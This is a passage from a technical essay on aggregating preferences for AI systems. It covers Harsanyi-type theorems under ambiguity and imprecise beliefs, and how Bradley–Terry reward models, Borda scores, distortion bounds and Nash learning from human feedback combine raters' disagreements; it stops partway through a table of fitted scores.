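Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud also give an example with smooth ambiguity preferences, which fall outside their theorem. In a simple case, Ana and Ben each give red a probability of 0.5, but they value an option by averaging the square roots of its utilities in the two states and squaring the result. Each then values f at 0.25 and prefers g. The conflict can still arise when people share a single probability if they add this kind of caution.

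### Zuber's theorem

Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, whose final version appeared in 2016, replaces the weak sure-thing principle with statewise dominance. His theorem has these premises:

- Everyone, including the planner, has complete, transitive and continuous preferences.
- Everyone follows statewise dominance. If an act is at least as good in every state and better in one, it is better overall.
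- Everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Tastes are diverse, as in the theorem for precise beliefs.
- The planner follows strong Pareto.

These premises allow people any attitude to ambiguity that respects dominance, including maxmin, Choquet, variational and Hurwicz preferences. Zuber nevertheless proves that the premises can all hold together only if everyone maximises subjective expected utility with the same probabilities. The planner must then rank acts by the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities, using the shared probabilities and positive weights. Zuber thus reaches Harsanyi's sum without assuming that anyone maximises expected utility when probabilities are unknown.

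Each act in the table, f or g, can be written as a grid of utilities with one row per person and one column per state. By the Pareto principle, the planner's ranking of acts can depend only on how good each row is for the person in that row. By statewise dominance, it can depend only on how good each column is for the planner, which is a weighted sum of the utilities in the column by Harsanyi's theorem. In the example, g is better when the acts are compared by row, but f is better when they are compared by column.

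For the two methods to agree on every grid, the planner's value must be a sum of separate contributions from each cell. Zuber credits this idea to Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin. Since utilities within a column also combine by a weighted sum, each cell must contribute the person's weight times a number for the state times the person's utility in that state. The state numbers become probabilities when rescaled to add up to 1. They are the same in every row, so everyone must rank acts by expected utility using the same probabilities.

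Zuber notes that Mongin and Pivato independently reached a similar conclusion in a more general setting, but with extra technical assumptions. Pivato and Tchouante cite Hayashi's later result that if everyone uses maxmin, or everyone uses Hurwicz's formula, the ex-ante Pareto principle leads to dictatorship even when beliefs are identical.

The theorem leaves open which premise to reject. Someone who trusts both unanimity and dominance can take it as a new argument for expected utility. But if people have good reasons to be cautious about unknown probabilities, the theorem shows that unanimity and dominance are too strong together.

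### Treating ambiguity aversion as a mistake

A planner could treat people's caution as an error and replace it with a probability. This works well for f and g. The planner doesn't have to choose a probability, since f has the higher sum for every possible mix of balls. If the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, both people would also prefer f once they knew that chance.

Some experiments support this view. Chen points out that in a typical Ellsberg experiment, someone else knows what is in the unknown urn, and people may sensibly avoid betting when someone else knows more than they do. When Chen removed this difference in information but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. People's apparent preference for known probabilities may therefore be a habit that protects them from being cheated, which they follow even when nobody can cheat them.

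However, a developer can't assume that its users are in that situation. The developer usually knows more than they do about how an AI system will behave, so their caution may be a reasonable response to that difference. The developer could test this by sharing what it knows and seeing whether users still prefer the safer option.

A player can arguably remove the ambiguity from Ellsberg's bet without learning anything about the urn. If the player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black, the chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. A player who understood this would have no reason to pay extra for the known urn. The planner can do the same by drawing the ball and then tossing a fair coin to decide whether to follow f or its reverse. Ana and Ben each have an even chance of the prize in both states, so the arrangement is worth 0.5 to each and has a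 sum of 1. Both prefer it to g, and so does every planner in the table of choices.

The coin toss solves this problem, but the theorems still apply. If the toss left each person 0.01 worse off, both would still prefer it to f, but its total would be 0.98, which is lower than f's in each state. The toss also works only if people evaluate it separately for each colour. If the planner tossed the coin first, some ambiguity-averse people would see only an even chance of getting either of two bets worth 0.3 each, and would still prefer g.

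The case for correcting people is weaker when only one person is affected. Suppose an assistant can get Ana either a sure 0.4 or a bet on red, and neither affects Ben. Ana prefers the sure option. To overrule her, the assistant needs a reason to think the chance of red is above 0.4, and the known range of 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't provide one.

For many questions, nobody has a better probability estimate to offer. Pivato and Tchouante doubt that objective probabilities exist for events such as a war or a financial crisis in 2060, and suggest that it may not be rational to describe such uncertainty with a single distribution. Danan and colleagues cite climate science, where researchers consider a range of probabilistic models plausible. A planner that treats refusing to choose a single probability as an error has to claim more knowledge than the experts have.

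### Relaxing the requirements on the planner

If people's caution is reasonable, the planner has to violate one of the theorems' other premises. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud show that it can add people's own values and respect unanimity if it gives up the weak sure-thing principle. They warn that the planner then has no complete ranking of acts conditional on an event and can't reason by dominance, and that this holds it to a lower standard of rationality than the people it serves. Losing the principle may be a serious drawback for an AI that has to keep revising its plans as it learns.

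The alternative is to keep dominance and respect unanimity less often. Suppose a planner has the same priors and caution as Ana and Ben but applies maxmin to their summed utility. It will still respect many of their preferences. If Ana alone chooses between a sure 0.4 and a bet on red, and Ben gets nothing either way, the planner prefers the sure option, as she does. It also agrees with Ben about the corresponding bet on black. But giving both of them their sure option produces g, which the planner considers worse than f. Private bets raised the same puzzle when people had different precise beliefs, except that here Ana and Ben want to avoid their bets.

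This planner distinguishes between risks that cancel out and risks that people share. Suppose a shared bet gives both Ana and Ben a prize worth 1 if the ball is red and nothing if it is black. Each person values both this bet and f at 0.3. The planner values f at 1 but the shared bet at only 0.6, because it is cautious only about uncertainty in the group's total. It would therefore choose g over the shared bet, as both people would. Fleurbaey's rule instead favours shared risks. A developer that cares about both ambiguity and equality would have to decide which concern matters more.

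The planner's caution about ambiguity doesn't have to match anyone else's. Pivato and Tchouante treat it as a question of prudence, separate from ethics and facts, and their restricted Pareto conditions don't determine it, even when people's attitudes to ambiguity differ. Infra-Bayesianism is an approach to designing AI agents that use sets of probability distributions and choose policies by their worst case. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a response to environments too complex for an agent to model exactly.

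Danan and colleagues would have the planner follow a shared preference only if it holds under every prior that each person considers possible. Ana thinks the chance of red could be 0.3 or 0.5, and she prefers g to f if it is 0.3 but f to g if it is 0.5. Ben prefers g if the chance is 0.7, but he also prefers f if it is 0.5. The planner therefore doesn't have to follow their shared preference for g.

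## Imprecise beliefs and incomplete preferences

The impossibility results so far assume a planner that can compare any two options. If the planner may leave some pairs unranked, it has fewer chances to contradict the people it serves, and the conflict over hedging disappears. But if people's beliefs are too far apart, the planner must still ignore someone or respect fewer of the agreements among them.

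Truman Bewley introduced the standard model of such preferences in 1986. A person with a Bewley preference has a utility function u and a set of priors P, and ranks act f at least as high as act g only if

Ep[u(f)] ≥ Ep[u(g)] for every p in P

Suppose Ana thinks the probability that a headache is harmless could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.95. Plain advice is worth between 0.7 and 0.95 to her, and the referral is worth 0.8, so she ranks neither above the other. Under maxmin, she preferred the referral with the same priors. She can still compare any two acts whose outcomes don't depend on the state.

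If Ana and Ben have Bewley preferences in the urn example, neither can rank f (the prize for one of them) against g (the smaller sure prize for both), so they have no shared preference for the planner to respect. When everyone has the same set of priors, a planner that uses this set and adds utilities never violates the Pareto principle, because if one option gives each person at least as much expected utility as another under every prior, it also gives at least as high a sum under every prior.

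### Priors that everyone shares

Danan and colleagues worked out what happens when people's sets of priors differ. Suppose that everyone, including the planner, has a Bewley preference, and that tastes are diverse, as in the earlier theorems. The planner then respects the Pareto principle if and only if two conditions hold:

- The planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.
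- Every prior in the planner's set also belongs to the set of each person with a positive weight.

Suppose Ana puts the probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6, and Ben puts it between 0.5 and 0.8. A planner that gives both of them some weight must keep its priors between 0.5 and 0.6. If it also allowed 0.45, it could contradict Ben on a private matter. Ben would rather have a prize if it rains than a 48% chance of the same prize, since he thinks the probability of rain is at least 0.5. Ana doesn't care whether he gets the prize, so the planner should rank the bet on rain at least as high as the 48% chance. But under a prior of 0.45, the bet is worse.

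The planner can choose any set within the shared range. It could use the single probability 0.55, which would let it rank every pair of options even though neither Ana nor Ben can. But one confident person can remove this freedom. If Ben became certain that the probability was exactly 0.6, the planner would have to adopt 0.6, however unsure Ana remained. If he settled on 0.61 instead, the planner would have to ignore either his beliefs or Ana's. Confident people therefore gain control over the planner's beliefs, whether or not their confidence is justified.

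Now suppose Ana's range is 0.2 to 0.4 and Ben's is 0.6 to 0.8. They have no prior in common, so the planner has to give one of them zero weight. Suppose the planner can choose between a bet, which gives Ana a prize worth 1 if it's dry and Ben the same prize if it rains, and a sure 0.55 for each of them. Both have at least a 0.6 chance of winning under their own priors, so both prefer the bet. But the bet produces a total of 1 whatever the weather, and the sure option produces 1.1, so a planner that weights them equally ranks the sure option higher under any prior. As before, unequal weights don't remove the conflict.

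Economists have found the same condition in models of betting. As Nakamura recounts, when a group's total wealth is the same in every state, no bet among its members can benefit them all if and only if their sets of priors have at least one prior in common. This condition is demanding for an AI with many users, because each new user can only shrink the set of shared priors, and a single user with an unusual forecast can leave it empty.

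The theorem also applies to people who can rank everything, such as those who use maxmin. Danan and colleagues separate out the unambiguous part of a person's preferences, which consists of the rankings that do not change when we mix both acts with the same third act. This part is a Bewley preference. For someone who uses maxmin, its set of priors is the one in the maxmin formula. The planner can therefore serve people with different attitudes to ambiguity if it follows only the unambiguous part of their preferences.

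### Priors that are more or less plausible

A set of priors treats each prior as either possible or impossible. Nakamura allows degrees of plausibility by giving each prior p a cost c(p), as in variational preferences. A person ranks f at least as high as g if

Ep[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ Ep[u(g)] for every p

As before, the most plausible priors have a cost of zero. A higher cost makes it easier for f to pass the test at that prior, so implausible priors rarely prevent a ranking.

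If the planner respects the Pareto principle and tastes are diverse, its utility must again be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The cost c0(p) that it assigns to each prior p must also be at least wi × ci(p) for every person i, where wi is that person's weight and ci(p) is the cost they assign to p. Some prior must have zero cost for the planner, so everyone with a positive weight must also assign that prior zero cost. The planner can therefore give everyone a positive weight only if they all share a most plausible prior.

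Suppose Ana's cost is k(p − 0.50)² and Ben's is k(p − 0.51)², where p is the probability of rain and k is positive. Their views are almost identical, but the planner must give one of them zero weight because Ana's cost is zero only at 0.50 and Ben's only at 0.51. If each had instead treated every prior within 0.1 of their favourite as fully possible, Ana's range would have been 0.40 to 0.60 and Ben's 0.41 to 0.61. The planner could then have counted both by using the overlap, 0.41 to 0.60.

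Graded beliefs cause this trouble because they act almost like precise beliefs when little is at stake. Let k be 1, and compare two options:

| | Ben | Ana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.01 if it rains | 0.01 if it's dry | 0.01 |
| Sure option | 0.00506 | 0.00496 | 0.01002 |

Both people rank the bet above the sure option, even though the bet's total is lower whatever the weather. If we multiply every number by 100, their doubts outweigh their small difference of opinion, and neither person can rank the two options. So the theorem rules out even tiny differences between favourite priors, but in this example overruling both people loses very little by their own estimates.

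### The proof

The first step of Nakamura's proof is the same as for precise beliefs and shows that the planner must add utilities. The rest shows that the planner's costs can't be too low.

Suppose that for some prior p* and some person i with weight w, the planner's cost c0(p*) is below w × ci(p*). With two states, we can draw w × ci(p) as a curve above the line of possible priors. Cost functions are convex, so the region on and above the curve is convex too. The planner's cost at p* is a point below this region, so a straight line can separate them. With more states, the line is replaced by a flat surface called a separating hyperplane.

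The line or surface gives us a number v(s) for each state s, and a number L, such that

- the sum over s of p(s) × v(s), plus w × ci(p), is at least L for every prior p
- the sum over s of p*(s) × v(s), plus c0(p*), is less than L.

We can use these numbers to construct a choice that violates the Pareto principle. Let act f give person i a utility of v(s)/w in each state s, and let act x give them L/w for sure. Because tastes are diverse, we can choose outcomes that leave everyone else indifferent between f and x. Person i ranks f at least as high as x by the first inequality, but the planner does not, by the second. The same argument proves Danan and colleagues' condition on shared priors if we set costs to zero inside each person's set of priors and to infinity outside it.

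The contradiction involves only one person's private affairs. Nakamura shows that the limits on the planner's utility and costs follow from two modest requirements. The planner must respect unanimity about sure outcomes and follow each person's preferences about acts that affect nobody else. Ignoring spurious agreement doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that lets people settle their own private bets still has to ignore someone when people share no most plausible prior.

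Another drawback is that this planner's preferences can be intransitive. With graded costs, it may rank f at least as high as g and g at least as high as h, but fail to rank f against h. If we require transitivity, the planner must have an ordinary Bewley preference, and its priors must be ones that everyone with a positive weight finds most plausible.

### Agreement between people with the same tastes

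To give weight to people with incompatible beliefs, a planner has to respect fewer of the agreements among them. Danan and colleagues propose common-taste Pareto, a condition that applies only when everyone ranks the possible outcomes, and all lotteries over them, in the same way. Gilboa and colleagues' restricted condition instead required people to share probabilities. Under common-taste Pareto, the planner still adds people's utilities, and each of its priors must be a weighted average of priors from their sets. If Ana's range is 0.2 to 0.4 and Ben's is 0.6 to 0.8, the planner can use any priors from 0.2 to 0.8 and give weight to both people.

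That leaves the planner a lot of freedom. It could adopt 0.5, which neither person considers possible, or it could use only 0.8 and disregard Ana's beliefs. It could also be unsure when everybody else is certain. If Ana were sure the probability was 0.25 and Ben were sure it was 0.75, the planner could regard every value in between as possible.

The condition doesn't protect private bets, because people's tastes don't agree on a bet that only Ana cares about. But Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, prove that the planner also follows any agreement that would survive if people exchanged beliefs. Each person must still find f at least as good as g under every prior in every person's set. The agreement to fight a duel fails this test, because neither man would fight if he accepted his opponent's estimate of the odds.

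Common-taste Pareto doesn't extend neatly to graded beliefs. Nakamura explains that costs are in units of utility, so rescaling a person's utilities also rescales their costs. The planner then can't combine beliefs separately from tastes. It is still an open question whether some other reasonable weakening of unanimity would work.

### Counting withheld judgement

The Pareto principle ignores people who can't decide between two options. Kurata and Nakamura think this indecision is also evidence about what people want. They propose that if nobody ranks one option at least as high as another, the planner shouldn't either.

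In their example, two politicians with opposite ideologies are considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| First politician | 30 | −70 |
| Second politician | −70 | 30 |
| Sum | −40 | −40 |

Both politicians think the probability of state A is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If it is 0.8, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to the first politician. If it is 0.2, the reform is worth 10 to the second. So neither can rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, and under the new condition the planner can't either. But a planner that weights them equally must prefer the status quo, because the reform lowers the sum in both states.

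The politicians share the same set of priors, but their agreement is spurious because each relies on a different prior in that set. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the conflict arises generally when tastes are diverse. If the planner applies their condition to all acts, it can give weight either to people who share one precise prior or to a single person.

They therefore also limit this condition to acts on which tastes agree. For any choice of one prior from each person's set, the planner's set must contain some weighted average of the chosen priors. Common-taste Pareto prevents the planner from adding beliefs that have no basis in anyone's priors, and the new condition prevents it from discarding too many.

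Suppose both politicians now expect the reform to yield 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if state A has a probability of at least 0.7. One puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither endorses the reform. Common-taste Pareto would still let the planner adopt it by using 0.8 as its only prior. The new condition requires the planner to include some prior between 0.3 and 0.6. Any such prior is below 0.7, so the planner can't rank the reform at least as high as the status quo.

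The two earlier pairs of forecasts about rain show what each condition allows.

| Condition | Ranges 0.4–0.6 and 0.5–0.8 | Ranges 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto on all acts | Priors within 0.5–0.6 | One person ignored |
| Withheld judgement on all acts | One person ignored | One person ignored |
| Pareto where tastes agree | Priors within 0.4–0.8 | Priors within 0.2–0.8 |
| Both conditions where tastes agree | Within 0.4–0.8, including all of 0.5–0.6 | Within 0.2–0.8, including at least one prior from 0.4–0.6 |

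Under both conditions, the planner must keep every prior that all the people share. Oddly, this means it has to stay undecided about some bets when people's ranges overlap, but can adopt a single prior, such as 0.5, and rank everything when the ranges are far apart. The conditions also prevent an AI with better evidence from ruling out priors that everyone else still considers possible.

### People who are unsure what they want

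People can also be undecided when they know all the probabilities, because they aren't sure of their own tastes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give each person a set of utility functions instead of a set of priors. The person ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

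The planner doesn't need any overlap between people's sets in this case. Under a technical condition, it respects the Pareto principle if and only if each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, plus a constant. Suppose the mixed answer's utility could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 for Ana and from 0.8 to 0.95 for Ben. Plain advice is still worth 1 to her and 0 to him, and the referral is worth 0 to her and 1 to him. With equal weights, the mixed answer has the highest sum whichever values are right. If Ana's weight is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3, plain advice scores 0.7 and the mixed answer scores between 0.59 and 0.775, so a planner that keeps all the possibilities can't choose between them. But the Pareto principle also allows the planner to settle on one pair of values, such as 0.6 and 0.875, and rank every answer.

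Danan and colleagues mention that these sets can also represent a person whose preferences are complete but only partly known to an observer. A developer is usually in the observer's position, because a few comparisons between answers can't determine a rater's exact utilities. The developer could keep the whole range of utilities that fit the data and choose among them only when the differences matter.

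Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add their condition on withheld judgement to this model. Whichever utility function is picked from each person's set, the planner's set must contain a weighted sum of those picked. The condition doesn't force the planner to ignore anyone here, provided all the functions strictly rank some pair of outcomes the same way. But if everyone's set includes the same utility function, the planner's set must include it too, up to the choice of unit and zero. The argument for the condition is weaker when the sets reflect only what the developer doesn't know, because then no rater has withheld a judgement.

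McCarthy and colleagues let one person's indecision have even more effect. In their strongest version, if Ana can't compare x and y, and everyone else finds x at least as good as y, the planner must not rank y at least as high as x. So if everyone else is indifferent, the planner can't rank the options equally or prefer y. If Ana's indecision also rules out a preference for x, the planner can't compare the options either.

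### A planner that distrusts everyone's beliefs

Mudekereza's planner, which suspects that people's beliefs are distorted, can rank every pair of options. It values an act f at

min over all p of (Ep[u0(f)] + λ × distance from p to the nearest prior in the planner's set)

The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When λ is low, the planner takes distant priors seriously. As λ grows without limit, the formula becomes maxmin.

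This planner always adopts one person's belief because of how Mudekereza assumes it selects its priors. It picks the set of priors that gives its best policy the highest value, among those that common-taste Pareto allows. Adding priors to a set can't raise a worst-case value, so the planner has no reason to keep more than one.

This rule can lead to wishful thinking. Suppose one policy is worth 1 if it rains and 0 if it's dry, another is worth 0.5 for sure, and two people give rain probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. If λ is high, the planner adopts the second person's 0.7 because that belief makes the first policy worth about 0.7, even though it has no evidence that the second person is the better forecaster. A planner that chose its priors by people's past accuracy would avoid this problem, but it would need a different theorem.

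Mudekereza also shows that limiting the planner to shared priors can make it average people's beliefs, though only under exact conditions. Suppose each person has a favourite prior and also considers every prior within a certain distance of it. If all the sets have the right size, they meet at a single point, which is an average of the favourites. For example, if two people's favourites are 0.3 and 0.7, and distance is measured in the ordinary way, each person must consider every prior within exactly 0.2 of their favourite, and the planner adopts 0.5. If the ranges were any narrower, the two people would share no priors, and if they were any wider, the planner could again choose among several.

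### Leaving beliefs unconstrained

Pivato and Tchouante avoid these problems by respecting unanimity only about events whose probabilities people almost agree on, such as the late decimal digits of a measured quantity. The approach also works when people have sets of priors rather than a single prior, and with any of the usual attitudes to ambiguity.

Suppose Ana is betting on the fraction of tomorrow that will be cloudy. One of her priors favours high fractions, with a density of 2s at each fraction s, and another favours low ones, with a density of 2(1 − s). She also considers every mixture of the two. The table gives her range of probabilities that a particular decimal digit of the fraction will be 7.

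| Digit | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| Third | 0.0995 | 0.1005 |

If Ana uses maxmin, she values a prize worth 1 at 0.05 when it depends on the first digit and at 0.0995 when it depends on the third. If she used the best case instead, she would value it at 0.15 and 0.1005. The gap between the worst-case and best-case values shrinks for later digits, so her priors and her caution eventually stop mattering.

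The planner must not contradict unanimous preferences about such bets in the long run. Under some technical assumptions, this is equivalent to the planner's utility being a weighted sum of people's utilities, with no negative weights. This condition allows the planner any set of priors, so two people whose probabilities for an event range from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8 can both have positive weight. A separate condition on acts with two outcomes keeps the planner's priors within people's combined range without constraining its utilities. A developer can adopt either condition without the other.

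This solution gives the planner the most freedom because it protects the fewest agreements. Nobody asks an AI assistant to bet on the third decimal of the cloud cover, and when people agree about a treatment or a law, the first condition alone gives the AI no reason to follow them.

### Choosing when the options are unranked

An AI has to choose even when its target doesn't rank the options, because doing nothing is also an option. The wider the planner's set of priors, the more often it can't rank the options. Suppose the planner must compare a sure amount with a bet that is worth 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. If its priors for rain range from 0.5 to 0.6, it can't rank the bet against sure amounts between 0.5 and 0.6, and if they range from 0.2 to 0.8, the same is true of all amounts between 0.2 and 0.8. A planner that keeps everyone's priors is therefore most often undecided about the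 questions on which people disagree most.

Picking arbitrarily between options it can't rank can leave the planner worse off. Suppose it starts with a referral worth 0.8 and can switch to plain advice, worth between 0.7 and 0.95. It can't rank the two, so it might switch. It might then switch to a slower referral worth 0.79, which it can't rank against plain advice either. It would end up with an option it considers worse than the one it started with. The planner could prevent this by switching only when another option is better under every prior, but the result would then depend on which option came first.

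The planner could also complete the ranking. Kurata and Nakamura describe an approach in which the incomplete ranking represents what the planner can justify objectively, and a second rule settles the remaining choices. Pivato and Tchouante cite a result of Danan and colleagues that any transitive completion meeting a mild continuity condition must assign each act a value between its lowest and highest expected utilities over the planner's priors. The unanimity conditions above don't determine how cautious the second rule should be.

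Completing incomplete rankings can also bring back the conflict that incompleteness removed. In the urn example, if the planner, Ana and Ben all use maxmin to complete their rankings, the planner again chooses f while both people choose g.

A developer could have the AI ask people what to do whenever its target leaves the options unranked. This helps if people can supply information that narrows the range of priors, but otherwise they may be just as undecided. An ordinary reward function ranks all the options, so a developer who trains a model with one has to complete the ranking before training starts, whether by a deliberate rule or by accident.

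## What training on raters' comparisons aggregates

How a developer fits a reward model determines how raters' disagreements become a single ranking of answers. If a Bradley–Terry model can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, which is Borda's voting rule. This ranking can differ from the ranking by summed utility. In practice, the scores have to come from a shared formula, and the ranking can then contradict a preference that all the raters share.

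### Borda scores

An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative, drawn from the answers that the developer uses for comparisons. Halpern and colleagues prove the equivalence for a single prompt with unlimited data. At the best fit, a small change in any score r(y) must leave the loss unchanged, which requires

average over z of 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = Borda score of y

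The left side is the model's predicted average win rate for y, and the right side is its actual average win rate. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

Suppose 60% of raters share Ana's utilities for the three headache answers, 40% share Ben's, and everyone always picks the answer they like better.

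| Answer | Average win rate against the other two | Fitted score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 60% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Mixed answer | 50% | 0 | 0.72 |
| Referral | 40% | −0.27 | 0.40 |

The fitted model predicts that plain advice beats the mixed answer 57% of the time and the referral 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% for both, so the model gets only the average of the two right. The mixed answer has the highest average utility, but the comparisons record only that it is everyone's second choice, not how much less they value it than their first.

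Reinforcement learning can then turn small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely, the probability of plain advice rises to 43% when β is 1 and to 93% when β is 0.1, so a weak penalty can give a 60% majority its favourite answer nearly every time.

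Borda's rule is known for favouring compromises, and it would favour one here if the raters had different preferences. Suppose 55% prefer plain advice to the mixed answer, 60% prefer plain advice to the referral, and 80% prefer the mixed answer to the referral. The mixed answer's average win rate is then 62.5%, compared with 57.5% for plain advice, so the model ranks the mixed answer first even though a majority prefers plain advice to each of the others.

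Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the last example, plain advice would then come first, so a step that looks like removing noise from the data can change which answer the model is trained to give.

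The same mathematics applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Chatbot Arena also fits one Bradley–Terry model to people with different needs, so it in effect uses Borda scores.

### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's Borda score depends on which alternatives raters compare it with. Developers usually sample those alternatives from a language model, which tends to produce the same answer in several wordings.

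In the example where the mixed answer came first, suppose the sample contains four wordings of plain advice, and raters split evenly between any two of them. The mixed answer is now compared four times with plain advice, which it does worst against, and only once with the weak referral, so its average win rate falls to 52%. Each wording of plain advice averages 53%, so plain advice now ranks first even though no rater's preferences have changed.

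Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. The four wordings then split roughly the weight that one would have had. If large scores are also slightly penalized, and raters' preferences vary smoothly between similar answers, adding a near-copy barely changes the fitted scores. The developer still has to decide how to measure similarity, because two answers that differ only in a drug dose may be close as text but very different for a patient.

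### What win rates leave out

Bradley–Terry raters don't always pick the answer they prefer, and how reliably they do so reveals something about intensity. Pooling their picks loses much of this information. Suppose 30% of raters gain 5 from answer y over answer y′, and 70% lose 1. A rater in the first group picks y with probability 1/(1 + e^−5), or 99.3%, and one in the second group does so 26.9% of the time. The overall win rate for y is

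0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 48.6%

A reward model fitted to these picks scores y′ higher than y. But y has the higher average utility, because 30% of raters gain 5 from it and 70% lose 1, for an average gain of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. If the minority gained 500 instead of 5, y's win rate would rise only to 48.8%, because a rater can pick y at most 100% of the time.

No other analysis of the win rate would solve this, because populations for which different answers are better can produce the same data. If every rater lost 0.055 from y, its win rate would also be 48.6%, but y′ would be the better answer.

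Aouad and colleagues describe the bias as a hidden set of weights. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The standard fit then points in the same direction as a weighted average of raters' utilities, with each rater weighted by the average variance of their picks. A rater who picks one answer 99.3% of the time has a variance of 0.007 on that pair, and one who picks it 26.9% of the time has a variance of 0.197. Raters with strong views therefore count for less than their utilities would justify.

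Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility this can cost. They put every rater's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater picks y over y′ with probability

1/(1 + e^−η(u(y) − u(y′)))

The parameter η, which is the same for all raters, sets how closely their choices follow their utilities. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the answer they prefer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method selects. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the selected policy achieves half of the highest possible average utility.

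The example with y and y′ fits this model with η = 5. The minority gives y a utility of 1 and y′ 0, while the majority gives y 0 and y′ 0.2. The averages are 0.30 for y and 0.14 for y′, so choosing y′ gives a ratio of 2.14. The ratio gets worse if the majority cares less. It approaches 2.53 when the majority is almost indifferent and just large enough to win.

For large η, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of choosing the Borda winner is at least about η and at most a constant times η². They also show that if each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

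(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

This is 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.53 when η is 5. For large η it is close to η/2. Distortion grows with η because inconsistent picks are the only evidence in the data of how strong a rater's preferences are, and raters with a high η are seldom inconsistent.

The results for standard training are much worse when it includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Gölz and colleagues compare policies that stay within the same distance of that model, the distortion can grow exponentially in η, and it has no upper limit if the developer samples the two answers in a pair together instead of independently. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". Measuring distortion also involves assuming that utilities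 between 0 and 1, with the same η for everyone, are the right ones to average, which is itself a choice of weights.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback achieves a distortion of about η/2, with or without the limit on distance. It looks for a policy whose answers raters prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time, without fitting a score for each answer. Training compares the model's answers with those of its earlier versions. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to Nash welfare, the product of people's rewards.

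With a single prompt and no penalty, the result is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. The majority margin of y over z is the share of raters who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that its average margin against every alternative is zero or positive. If one answer beats each of the others by majority, the lottery always selects it. In the earlier example with win rates of 55%, 60% and 80%, it selects plain advice. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

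The maximal lottery randomises when majorities form a cycle. Suppose plain advice beats the mixed answer 60% to 40%, the mixed answer beats the referral 65% to 35%, and the referral beats plain advice 70% to 30%. The margins are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The lottery then gives plain advice with probability 3/9, the mixed answer with 4/9 and the referral with 2/9. Its average margin against each answer is zero. Against plain advice, for example, it is 4/9 × (−0.2) + 2/9 × 0.4 = 0.

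A planner that ranks policies by majority in this way can't satisfy Harsanyi's premises, because its preferences may be cyclic and no utility function can represent a cycle. The method also doesn't account for how strong raters' preferences are. When 30% of raters gain 5 and 70% lose 1, it always chooses y′, just as the Borda rule does. The method's advantage is a better worst-case guarantee.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

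When each answer's score can be set independently, the Bradley–Terry model respects unanimity about answers. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score also changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that with Bradley–Terry and a wide range of similar fitting methods, every rater can prefer one answer to another while the fitted model gives the second a higher score.

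*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) simplified the construction to four answers. In a small example of this type, answers have two features, detail and brevity. Two raters always want more detail, and a third always wants more brevity. They compare every pair of answers, and the developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to their comparisons.

| Answer | Detail | Brevity | Fitted score |
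|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improved | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |
| Long | 1 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Very long | 3 | −4 | 0.88 |

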